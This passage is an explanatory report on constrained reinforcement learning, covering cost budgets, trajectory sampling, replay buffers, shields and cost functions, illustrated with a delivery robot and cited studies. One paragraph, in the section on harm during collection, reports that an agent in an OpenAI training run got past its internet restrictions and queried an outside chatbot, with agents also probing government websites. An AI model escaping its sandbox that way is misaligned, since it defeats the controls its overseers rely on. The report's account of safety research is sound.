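# Trajectory sampling in constrained reinforcement learning

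## Rollouts, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward signal scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost signal, which measures unsafe behaviour, and a limit on that cost. Most of the methods come from robotics and simulated control. Researchers have since applied them to language models, where the reward measures helpfulness and the cost measures harmful text.

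To find out whether a program stays within its cost limit, the trainer usually has to use trajectory sampling. The trainer runs the program from a start state to the end of a task, records every step, and repeats this until there are enough records to estimate the cost and decide how to change the program. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), also use the term for choosing which states to update during planning by following simulated trajectories instead of sweeping through every state. Researchers who work with learned models of the world use it for propagating simulated states through an ensemble of these models to see how far the predictions spread.

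### A delivery robot

For a robot delivering parcels along a busy pavement, the *state* at any moment is the information that matters for what happens next: the robot's position, its speed and the positions of the people around it. An *action* is what the robot does in that state, such as braking or steering slightly left. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action, so the same state can lead to different actions. An *episode* is one delivery from start to finish, and a *rollout* or *trajectory* is the record of its states and actions in order.

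Each step of the rollout has a reward and a cost. The *reward* measures progress on the task, here the distance covered towards the address. The *cost* is 1 if the robot is too close to a person on that step and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the *budget* is 25 per episode, so on average the robot may be too close to somebody on 2.5% of its steps. The trainer collects 20 episodes before each change to the policy.

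The robot is invented, but its numbers are typical. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a suite of simulated tasks in which robots drive to goals or press buttons and incur costs for entering hazard areas or touching fragile objects. It reports results against a cost limit of 25, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same limit throughout. *SB-TRPO* (2025) collects 20,000 steps per round of training from 20 parallel copies of the environment, or 1,000 steps per copy. Costs of 0 or 1 are also common. In the driving tasks of *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), for example, a vehicle incurs a cost of 1 when it hits an obstacle or leaves the road.

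Without a constraint, costs in such tasks are well above the limit. Ji and colleagues trained robots with PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignores cost. The cost reached 1.93 times the limit for a simple robot driving to goals and 16 times the limit for a car-like robot pressing buttons.

The threshold of 25 does not come from the theory. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the threshold as a setting that a person selects. A value of 25 may be far too high for a real pavement.

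### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a distribution of start states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own budget. With a single cost the problem is

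$$\text{maximize } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $J_R(\pi)$ is its average total reward over all the rollouts it could produce, each weighted by its probability. $J_C(\pi)$ is the same average for total cost, and $d$ is the budget, which is 25 for the robot.

Many papers discount the totals by multiplying the amount added at step $t$ by $\gamma^t, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. This can be an odd choice for safety, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a close approach at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) drop the discount from one of their constraints, noting that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one. The robot's budget is also an undiscounted count of steps.

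A designer who subtracts the cost from the reward and maximizes the difference has to fix an exchange rate between the two in advance. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula gives the right rate for a desired level of safety. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot, which earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot earned its reward but incurred enormous costs, and with a penalty of 5 it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. In a CMDP, the designer sets the permitted cost and the algorithm sets the exchange rate, often as an adjustable weight on cost called the *multiplier*.

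Critics object that a constraint only moves the difficulty to the cost function, which someone still has to write and may get wrong. Ray and colleagues accept that people must specify the cost or supply the data from which to learn it. They conjecture, without testing it, that a cost function such as "do not physically strike a human" will transfer between tasks better than a reward function will. That is plausible for a robot, though penalizing it for getting "too close" still requires someone to choose a distance.

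### Why the cost needs sampling

The difficulty in the CMDP lies in the innocent-looking $J_C(\pi)$. The probability of a particular rollout is a product:

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi_t\,P_t.$$

Here $\mu(s_0)$ is the chance that the rollout starts in state $s_0$. At each step $t$, $\pi_t$ is short for $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the chance that the policy picks the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $P_t$ is the chance that this action leads to the next recorded state. The trainer knows $\pi_t$ because the policy is the trainer's own network. But $P_t$ depends on how a pedestrian reacts to a robot approaching from behind, for which nobody has a formula.

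Achiam and colleagues note that linear programming can find the best policy without sampling if the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known. Neither condition holds for the robot. Even a perfect simulator of the pavement would not allow an exact calculation, because a 1,000-step episode with only four possible actions per step has about $10^{602}$ different action sequences.

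So the trainer runs the policy $N$ times and averages. If $C(\tau_i)$ is the total cost of rollout $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat J_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(\tau_i).$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the average over episodes is unbiased when the episodes are independent and come from the policy in question. This means that over many repetitions the average neither overstates nor understates the true value, though a single batch can still be far off. Practical algorithms often accept a small systematic error in return for less noise.

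Reported average costs can still be quite uncertain. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, one algorithm finished a goal-reaching task with an average cost of 23.3, which is 1.7 below the limit of 25, but the confidence interval extended 11.4 from that average on its wider side.

The estimate also holds only for the conditions that produced the rollouts. In Ray and colleagues' benchmark, each episode begins with a new random layout of obstacles, so the cost is averaged over layouts as well. If a robot trains only on quiet streets, its measured cost is an estimate for quiet streets and may not hold on busy ones.

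### One turn of the training loop

Suppose the robot's current policy has just completed 20 deliveries. The trainer checks the 20,000 recorded steps and finds 620 on which the robot was too close to a person. The estimated cost is therefore 31 per episode, which is 6 over budget. The policy needs to change, but the trainer can't tell how from the total alone.

The trainer has to trace the cost back to particular actions, usually by computing each action's *advantage*. Let $V_C(s)$ be the average future cost from state $s$ if the robot follows its policy, and $Q_C(s,a)$ the average future cost if it first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The cost advantage of the action is $A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s)$. Suppose the robot comes up behind a slow walker. The policy squeezes past half the time, at an average future cost of 20, and waits the other half, at an average future cost of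 4. The average for the state is 12, so squeezing past has a cost advantage of +8 and waiting has one of −8. Despite the name, a positive cost advantage is bad, since it means the action leads to a higher cost than the policy's average. The reward advantage is defined in the same way and may well be higher for squeezing past, because waiting slows the delivery.

The update then shifts probability towards actions that earn reward and, when the cost is over budget, away from actions that add cost. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm follows this pattern. It samples rollouts from the current policy and uses them to estimate the change in the network's parameters that would raise reward fastest, the change that would raise cost fastest, the gap between measured cost and budget, and how sharply the policy's action probabilities shift as the parameters change. The algorithm needs the last estimate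 to keep each update small. It then computes a new policy from all four and samples again.

The algorithm has to sample again because the update makes the old rollouts out of date. The old policy produced them, so they are *on-policy* data for that policy and *off-policy* data for the new one. Their average of 31 is an estimate of the old policy's cost, and the new policy may reach states that the old one never entered. This mismatch also makes it hard to check a proposed policy against the budget before running it, which Achiam and colleagues give as the reason the exact constrained update is difficult to carry out. Some algorithms discard each batch after one update, while others keep old rollouts and correct for the mismatch.

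The 620 close steps are harmless in a simulator, but on a real pavement they would put people at risk before the trainer could count them. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separate algorithms that aim for safety once training has converged from those that also aim for it during training. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training, because a policy that ends up safe may have behaved dangerously while it was being trained.

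### Four things a constraint can demand

The budget of 25 limits an average, but a designer might want to limit something else. The designer's choice of what to limit determines what the trainer has to look for in a rollout.

The CMDP above constrains the **expected total cost**, which is an average over rollouts, so a delivery with 400 close steps is acceptable if enough others have none. This is wrong for some purposes. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. Using less energy on other trips doesn't make up for running out on this one. Wachi and colleagues list a stricter version, in which the total must stay within budget in every rollout, with probability 1. An algorithm can track this by adding the remaining budget to the state. The robot would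 start with 25, subtract 1 for each close step, and have to avoid going below zero.

**No violation at any step.** Every step of every rollout must be free of violations with probability 1, so one violation in one rollout is enough to show that the policy fails. Since costs are never negative, requiring an expected total cost of exactly zero is equivalent. This is why the experiments in *SB-TRPO* set the cost limit to 0 even for algorithms designed to limit average cost.

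A **chance constraint** limits the probability of a violating rollout. The trainer classifies each rollout as violating or not, and the share of violating rollouts must stay below a level such as 10%. A rollout can count as violating if it contains any violation, as in Wachi and colleagues' version, or if its total cost reaches some threshold, as in Chow and colleagues'.

Chance constraints are hard to optimize directly, and Wachi and colleagues describe a common way round. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps:

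$$P(\text{at least one violation}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}].$$

An expected-cost budget of 0.1 therefore guarantees that at most 10% of deliveries include a close approach. The existing budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, since a probability can't exceed 1. But the smaller budget can be stricter than necessary. If one delivery in 20 includes a close approach, and each of those deliveries has 100 close steps, the probability is 5%, well within the 10% limit, but the expected cost is 5, which is 50 times the budget. The probability and the expected cost are equal if the episode ends at the first violation, because the total cost can then only be 0 or 1. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this case. Mestres and colleagues avoid substituting expected cost for probability by scoring a whole rollout 1 if it stays safe throughout and 0 if it does not.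 The probability of staying safe is then the average score, which sampling can estimate.

**A limit on the average cost of the worst rollouts.** This measure is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which comes from finance. Let $Z$ be the total cost of a rollout and take a confidence level $\alpha$ of 0.9. The *value at risk*, VaR, is the smallest number that at least 90% of rollouts do not exceed. CVaR is the average cost in the worst 10%. Chow and colleagues use a formula from the work of Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000):

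$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\right\},$$

where $(Z-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $\nu$, or zero if it does not. Setting $\nu$ to the value at risk gives the minimum. Notation varies between papers: *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* writes $\alpha$ for the size of the bad tail, so the same measure has $\alpha = 0.1$ there.

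Three invented batches of 20 deliveries show how far the measures can diverge. Suppose for the moment that each batch represents its policy perfectly.

| Batch | Total costs of the 20 rollouts | Average cost | Rollouts with any violation | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 in every rollout | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| B | 0 in eighteen, 250 in two | 25 | 10% | 250 |
| C | 0 in eight, 1 in twelve | 0.6 | 60% | 1 |

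All three policies meet the budget of 25 on average cost, but none meets a ban on violations. If the limit is a 10% chance of any violation, only B passes, although its robot spent 500 steps too close to people and C's robot spent 12. Under a CVaR limit of 50, A and C pass and B fails. The value at risk for B is 0 because 90% of its deliveries have zero cost, so a limit on value at risk would not detect the two bad deliveries. CVaR includes their costs, but with a batch of 20, its estimate depends on only two rollouts.

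## How rollouts are collected, and what happens when something intervenes

The trainer in the delivery robot example collected 20 complete deliveries, changed the policy once, and then needed new deliveries. Many trainers reuse their old rollouts instead, and few would let a half-trained robot carry out every action it proposes on a real pavement. Reusing rollouts and blocking actions both affect what a recorded cost means.

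### Fresh batches

An on-policy algorithm learns from rollouts that the current policy has just produced. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) describes a typical version. The trainer estimates the average cost and the advantages from a batch of these rollouts, then adjusts the network slightly on each of several small random parts of the batch, called minibatches. It then discards the batch and runs the new policy.

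Batch sizes vary a lot. *SB-TRPO* collects 20,000 steps per round. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller batches to train a simulated agent to cross a city grid without running into pedestrians. On the larger of its two maps, the standard algorithm collects 2,048 actions per update, splits them into minibatches of 512 and goes through the whole batch eight times. An episode can last 800 steps, so a batch may hold fewer than three full episodes. In language-model training, a batch usually consists of several responses to each of many prompts.

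Going through a batch eight times means that the data is already slightly out of date by the second pass, because the network has changed. In the slow-walker example, squeezing past and waiting were equally likely, with future costs of 20 and 4. Suppose the first few passes reduce the probability of squeezing past to 10%. The batch average is still 12. The trainer can correct it by multiplying each sample by an *importance weight*, which is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The weight is 0.2 for squeezing past and 1.8 for waiting, and the corrected average is

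$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 4 = 5.6.$$

This correction accounts only for the robot's choice in this state. It doesn't account for how often the robot ends up behind a slow walker, and the future costs of 20 and 4 still come from the old policy's later behaviour. Correcting a whole rollout would require multiplying the weights of all its steps. A weight of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps multiplies to about 21,000, so a single rollout could outweigh the rest of the batch. Zhang and colleagues correct only the individual actions, and exclude from the update any state where the new policy's action probabilities have moved too far from the old ones.

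### Replay buffers

An off-policy algorithm stores a *transition* (the state, action, reward, cost and next state) in a *replay buffer* after each step. For each update, it draws a random sample of old and new transitions from the buffer. Once the buffer is full, new transitions replace the oldest ones.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, train this way on four simulated tasks. They draw 128 transitions at a time and update the networks once per environment step.

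| Task | Longest episode (steps) | Whole training run (steps) | Buffer capacity (transitions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Regulating blood glucose | 200 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Walking a four-legged robot over rough ground | 3,000 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |

Every buffer is large enough to hold the entire run, so if the trainer samples uniformly, as is usual, the poor first episodes are as likely to be drawn at the end of training as the most recent ones.

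Replay reduces the number of steps needed in the environment. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) report in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their replay-based algorithm was up to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than on-policy ones. Their definition of efficiency is sensible for safety because it counts both the steps an algorithm takes and the violations it commits before reaching a given reward.

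The trainer can't simply average the costs in the buffer, though. If the robot's cost per delivery has risen from 15 to 31, and the buffer holds equal numbers of deliveries from the old and current policies, the average is 23. That is under the budget of 25, although the current policy exceeds it by 6. If the policy is becoming safer, the average overstates its cost, and the trainer may keep penalizing behaviour that has already stopped.

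Replay algorithms therefore learn from single transitions instead of whole-rollout totals. A transition stays valid after the policy changes, because a pedestrian reacts to what the robot did and not to the probabilities behind it. The trainer uses transitions to fit a *cost critic*, a network that predicts future cost from a state and an action. The critic's target for a recorded transition is

$$y = c + \gamma\, Q_C(s', a'),$$

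where $c$ is the recorded cost, $s'$ is the recorded next state and $a'$ is an action that the *current* policy would take there. Once the robot has learned to wait behind slow walkers, the predicted costs of the states leading up to them fall too, without any new rollouts.

This works only if $Q_C(s', a')$ is accurate for actions that may never have occurred in that state. The network extrapolates when it has few or no examples. Liu and colleagues note that methods with an adjustable penalty on cost rely heavily on accurate estimates for the current policy, which makes these methods hard to combine with replay. Rare violations are also easy to miss when sampling from a buffer of a million transitions, so some designers keep a separate buffer for them.

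### Where a rollout ends

The robot's budget applies to a complete delivery, but a recording can end before the delivery does. Suppose the trainer runs 20 copies of the robot for 500 steps each instead of 1,000, so that each record covers half a delivery. If the 31 close steps are spread evenly, the average per record is 15.5, and the policy will wrongly appear to be well within budget if the trainer treats the records as complete.

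Leaving out unfinished deliveries causes a different error. Long deliveries are more likely to be unfinished, and they may be long because the streets were crowded. The usual remedy is to add the cost critic's prediction for the rest of the episode at the point where the recording stopped. This prediction is a guess, though often a reasonable one.

A time limit can also stop a rollout while a robot is still in danger, such as in the middle of a crowd at step 1,000. If the limit exists only for convenience, the trainer should add the predicted remaining cost. The remaining cost is zero if the robot has delivered its parcel and the task is over. The last state can look the same in both cases, so the record has to show why the rollout ended.

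Many environments also end the episode at the first violation. Ascari and colleagues' city grid does this, so a rollout can't show what would have happened next. A robot that would have brushed against only one pedestrian has the same record as one that would have gone on to hit five more. A trainer can use these records to estimate the chance of a first violation, but not to check whether a policy stays within a budget of 25 close steps per delivery. The policy also gets no practice at recovering from a violation. Ascari and colleagues' experiments have this limitation even though they criticize an earlier method for assuming that unsafe events end the episode. They argue that a car that bumps into another can usually keep driving.

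Ending episodes early also changes the incentives. On the city grid, the only reward is for reaching the goal, so a violation forfeits it. In a task where every step has a negative reward, ending the episode early would improve the total, and a policy could learn to violate the constraint for that reason. In the blood-glucose task used by Cao and colleagues, rewards are zero or below within the permitted range, but a reading outside it gives a reward of −1,000, a penalty large enough that leaving the range early would not improve the total.

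### Harm during collection

The report so far has assumed that the violations recorded during training are tolerable. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue that having to commit violations in order to learn is the fundamental problem with trial and error outside a simulator. Without prior knowledge or a model of its environment, a policy learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one.

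Adding a cost constraint doesn't remove this problem, because the algorithm has to learn from violations before it can avoid them. In the quadrotor task, Cao and colleagues counted an average of 2,437 violations for an algorithm that ignored safety, and 262,756 for one with an adjustable penalty on cost. The second algorithm also earned almost no reward, so it may have been badly tuned, but the constraint still gave no protection during training.

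These quadrotors were simulated, but a language-model agent with tools may act on real computers during training, and the network restrictions around it may fail. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past such restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents probing US government websites and reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

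### Blocking, replacing and taking over

The obvious precaution is to check each action before it takes effect. In a scheme by Saunders and colleagues, a human watches the program play a slowed-down Atari game and replaces any catastrophic action it proposes with a safe one. When this happens, the program receives a penalty instead of its reward. The researchers record each proposed action and whether the human blocked it. After four and a half hours, they train a classifier on this data to take over the blocking for the rest of training.

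The researchers defined a catastrophe for each of three games, and a program with no oversight caused more than 10,000 of them in each game. Blocking prevented all of them in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, which had more varied ways to die, blocking cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but the program still found situations that the classifier misjudged. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, and they estimated that other Atari games would take years of human time.

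They also tested whether a program could do without the blocker once it had learned to avoid catastrophes. In *Pong* they stopped blocking and left only a penalty, larger than anything the program could win in an episode. The program mostly avoided the forbidden area, but its catastrophe rate settled above zero. As catastrophes became rarer, the training data contained fewer examples of them, so the program had to cause new ones periodically to relearn how bad they were.

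An automatic checker of this kind is often called a *shield*. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that uses a model of the environment to compute every state an action could lead to, with a margin for uncertainty. The shield approves the action only if all of those states are safe and each leaves at least one safe action available. If the model covers everything that can happen, the shield is guaranteed never to approve an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

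Suppose the robot proposes to steer 10 degrees to the left and the largest angle that passes the check is 4 degrees. The shield can respond in several ways:

- With *action replacement*, it substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal, such as braking or a random choice from the approved actions.
- With *action projection*, it picks the closest safe action, here 4 degrees.
- With *action masking*, it removes the unsafe angles beforehand, so the policy can only choose among safe ones.

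Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position. All of them kept the system safe, and replacement, though the crudest, gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Both tasks have well-understood physics, and the methods don't apply without a model that covers the safety-relevant dynamics. When designers use them around people, they often settle for a weaker guarantee that doesn't cover violations caused by others.

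A *recovery policy* is a second controller, usually a simple and cautious one, that takes over for longer than one action. It steers the system out of danger and then hands control back. People can do this too. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes recent robot-training systems in which an operator takes the controls whenever exploration becomes unsafe or unproductive. It proposes giving most of that work to a second learned program, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control, with a human as backup.

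### Which action to record

When a shield intervenes, the policy proposes one action and the robot carries out another. For example, the policy might propose squeezing past a slow walker, but the shield makes the robot wait.

If the trainer stores the **proposed** action, the buffer will contain a transition in which the robot "squeezed past" and nothing bad happened. After enough of these, the cost critic predicts a future cost of 4 for squeezing past, the same as for waiting, so nothing in the cost data discourages the policy from proposing the dangerous action. The prediction is correct while the shield is in place, because a proposal to squeeze past leads to waiting. If somebody removes the shield, the prediction is far too low, because the actual cost of squeezing past is 20. Cao and colleagues describe a related problem with rewards. Many different unsafe proposals lead to the same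 executed action, so the critic can't tell them apart, and the policy gets little information about how to improve.

If the trainer stores the **executed** action, each transition accurately records what the robot did. But squeezing past never appears in the data, so the critic has to extrapolate its cost from other situations. On-policy algorithms also assume that the recorded actions came from the policy. If the policy would choose to wait only once in a hundred times and the shield makes it wait every time, the recorded actions will be much more cautious than the policy is.

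A common compromise is to store the proposed action with a penalty. Saunders and colleagues did this, and Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for triggering the shield improved training in their experiments. *UniIntervene++* describes RLIF, which turns the start of a human takeover into a negative reward. RLIF needs the human's decision to step in, but the correction itself doesn't have to be good. The drawback of penalties is that someone must choose their size, which brings back the fixed trade-off between reward and safety that the constrained formulation was meant to avoid.

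It is probably safest to store both the proposed and the executed action, with a flag for the intervention. The trainer can then distinguish how often the shielded robot violates the constraint from how often the policy would have done so on its own, which are easy to confuse. A low count of executed violations is evidence only about the shielded robot.

### What a critic learns from safe data

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* why training a safety critic on safe behaviour can fail. In one of their tasks, a robot arm has to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. A task policy proposes movements, and a filter changes each one as little as possible while keeping the critic's predicted safety above a threshold.

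In earlier work, the critic learned from the rollouts of a cautious safety policy. Such a policy might never grasp the bag, so the buffer contained almost no examples of grasping or dragging it. As a result, the critic made good predictions for actions that didn't need checking but poor ones for grasping and dragging, which the task policy proposes and the filter needs to evaluate.

Nakamura and colleagues fill the buffer with data from both policies. The rollouts take place inside a learned model of the environment, so risky ones cause no real spills. On a real robot arm, 80% of attempts completed the task safely, compared with 38% for a filter that simply switches to the safety policy near danger. Their method also uses a smoother measure of how close the robot is to failure, and the baseline was a different kind of filter, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the mixed data.

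### When switching destabilizes training

Cao and colleagues found that a safety controller can disrupt the learning algorithm even when it prevents every violation. They used an established design called Simplex, in which a fallback controller takes over as soon as a safety margin falls to a threshold. The margin is

$$\Delta(s) = 1 - s^\top P s,$$

where $s$ measures how far the system is from its resting point and the matrix $P$ comes from a model of the physics. The margin is 1 at the resting point and 0 at the edge of the region in which the fallback controller can guarantee safety.

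In a test with the cart and pole, the fallback controller always steered the cart towards the centre, while the learned policy earned reward for holding it at a target, which was set at the centre, 0.1 metres away or 0.2 metres away. The further the target was from the centre, the more the two controllers worked against each other. With the two off-centre targets, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. At about the same time, the critic's prediction error rose sharply and the policy stopped improving.

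They attribute the result to a jump in the data at each switch. Transitions come from the learned policy on one side of the threshold and from a controller that behaves quite differently on the other, and a neural network has trouble fitting the jump. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but conflict between the goals also made interventions more frequent, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of abrupt switches from that of having a lot of fallback data.

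Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a^{\theta} + \lambda\,a^{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $a^{\theta}$ is the learned policy's action, $a^{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback controller's action, and the weight $\lambda$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. The blend also reduces random exploration near danger. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the action is halfway between the two, and the variance from the policy's randomness falls to a quarter. Because the executed action still depends on the learned one, the algorithm can work out how a change in the policy would have changed the outcome, which is impossible after a complete switch to the fallback controller.

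On the cart and pole, neither method had any violations, and AutoSafe earned an average reward of 478, compared with 385 for Simplex. On the quadrotor, AutoSafe earned 741 with no violations, while Simplex earned 17.5 and averaged 50 violations. Simplex did slightly better on blood glucose.

AutoSafe's headline result of zero violations on all four tasks depends partly on the intervention threshold. Cao and colleagues' main results for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot use a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each of these two tasks. At 0.75, neither AutoSafe nor Simplex had any violations on the four-legged robot, and Simplex earned more reward. So the evidence that smooth blending helps is strong for the quadrotor and weaker elsewhere.

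### Shielding a whole manoeuvre

A shield that checks one action at a time can allow a series of actions that leads to a state with no safe way out. Ascari and colleagues address this by shielding *options*, which are ready-made behaviours that last many steps. In their city grid, each option is to drive to the next intersection in one of four directions.

Before the agent chooses, their shield multiplies the probability of each option by the estimated chance that the option will finish safely, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the policy is equally likely to choose two options, and their estimated chances of finishing safely are 0.2 and 1, the new probabilities are 0.17 and 0.83. The agent then carries out whichever option it draws, so the proposed and executed options are always the same and there is no need to choose which to record.

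The chance that an option $o$ will finish safely is the product of the chances for its individual steps, averaged over the ways it could unfold. Ten steps with a 98% chance each give only 82%. A critic learns this quantity from single transitions, with the target

$$y = P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\big[\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s', o)\big].$$

The first factor comes from a set of hand-written safety rules, and $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that the option ends on reaching $s'$. Because the options never change, data from an early policy is as useful as new data for estimating how safe each option is, no matter how much the choice between options has changed since.

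The researchers trained each method for 500,000 steps and counted violations during training. They compared two versions of the shield, one whose critic learned during the run and one whose critic was trained beforehand. The first comparison in the table is with an unshielded policy that uses the same options and has an adjustable cost penalty.

| Map | Comparison | Fewer violations, critic learned during the run | Fewer violations, critic trained beforehand |
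|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Adjustable penalty | 83% | Near-zero violations |
| Small, with unreliable steering | Adjustable penalty | 80% | 99% |
| Small, with unreliable steering | Shield on single actions | 75% | 98% |

The percentage cuts are similar on the two maps, but the numbers of violations are quite different. In the runs that Ascari and colleagues used to tune the penalty method, the chosen settings led to about 773 violations on the large map and 77 on the small one. Cuts of 83% and 80% would leave roughly 130 and 15. The shield on single actions also led to few violations on the large map, but the agent never learned to reach the goal there.

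The experiments assume correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, which a robot on a pavement would not have. The near-zero counts also appear to exclude the separate phase that collected the critic's training data. To learn that an option ends among pedestrians, the critic needs transitions from an agent that drove towards them. Collecting those transitions is harmless in a simulator, but on a real street it would require its own shield.

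## How a rollout is checked against a constraint

After 20 deliveries, the trainer has 20,000 recorded steps but no costs for them. Usually a few lines of code assign each step a cost, then use a delivery's costs to decide whether it met the constraint. Sometimes a person does this instead.

### Programmed cost functions

A programmed cost function takes the state and action at one step and returns a number. The delivery robot's function could find the distance to the nearest person and return 1 if it is less than one metre. Benchmarks use similar rules. In one task used by Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a robot runs along an avenue with a boundary on each side, and its cost is

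$$c(s_t) = \mathbb{1}(|y_t| > y_{\lim}) + \mathbb{1}(\|v_t\| > v_{\lim}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the robot's sideways position, $v_t$ is its velocity, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A step on which the robot is both out of bounds and speeding has a cost of 2, so the total cost can exceed the number of unsafe steps.

Even "too close" takes some work to define. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use a driving simulator in which a car is too close to another if

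$$\exp\big(-30\,(10\,d_x^2 + 2\,d_y^2) + 0.3\big) \ge 0.4,$$

where $d_x$ is the distance between them across the road and $d_y$ the distance along it. The rule draws an ellipse around the car that is about 2.2 times as long as it is wide. That is a sensible shape for traffic, but someone had to pick every constant in it. The simulator also supplies exact positions. A real robot has to estimate them from its sensors, so the code can be right and the cost still wrong.

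### Yes-or-no and graded costs

A yes-or-no cost is the same for passing somebody at 90 centimetres as at 10. A graded cost could be the shortfall from one metre, which is 0.1 at 90 centimetres and 0.9 at 10. Suppose a delivery through a crowd has 50 steps at 90 centimetres, and a delivery on a quiet street has 10 steps at 10 centimetres. The yes-or-no totals are 50 and 10, so only the crowded delivery exceeds the budget of 25. The graded totals are 5 and 9, so the quiet delivery is worse, but neither exceeds 25. A designer who switches to graded costs therefore also needs a new budget.

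A yes-or-no cost also stays at 0 until a violation happens, so the policy gets no warning. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, suspected that this was why policies trained with a cost limit of zero still commit violations. On simulated navigation tasks, they tested CPO (the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues) and PPO-Lagrangian (a version of PPO with an adjustable multiplier on cost). Both still violated the constraint after training converged. A limit of −1, which no policy can meet when costs are never negative, eliminated CPO's violations but sharply reduced its reward. It made no real difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

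He and colleagues then charged the robot for every movement towards the nearest hazard:

$$c(s_t) = \max\big(d(s_{t-1}) - d(s_t),\, 0\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance to it. CPO soon stopped violating the constraint but again lost reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward. When they removed the maximum, so that moving away earned a negative cost, neither algorithm reached zero. The arithmetic suggests why. Without discounting, the costs add up to $d(s_0) - d(s_T)$, so the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. A robot could drive straight through a hazard and still have a negative total.

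They eventually solved this by searching for a cost function automatically. They generated 50 small neural networks at random, added each one's output to the original cost, and trained both algorithms with the sum. They then kept the 10% of networks that led to the fewest violations, altered them slightly and repeated the process. The best network eliminated violations in the original task and in three others with different goals or obstacles, but somewhat reduced reward. It assigned a cost to positions just outside each hazard. A hand-set safety margin three times the usual size also eliminated violations, but led to much less reward.

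He and colleagues blame yes-or-no costs for the original failures, but their appendix defines the cost of entering a hazard as the depth of the incursion, which is graded. Like a yes-or-no cost, this cost is zero everywhere outside the hazard. Their results are therefore better evidence for a warning zone than for grading.

A cost with a warning zone is useful for training, but the trainer should still count actual violations separately. In these experiments, the number of actual violations reached zero but the combined cost stayed above its limit of zero, so anyone who looked only at the combined cost would have concluded that the policy had failed.

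### Totals and checks at every step

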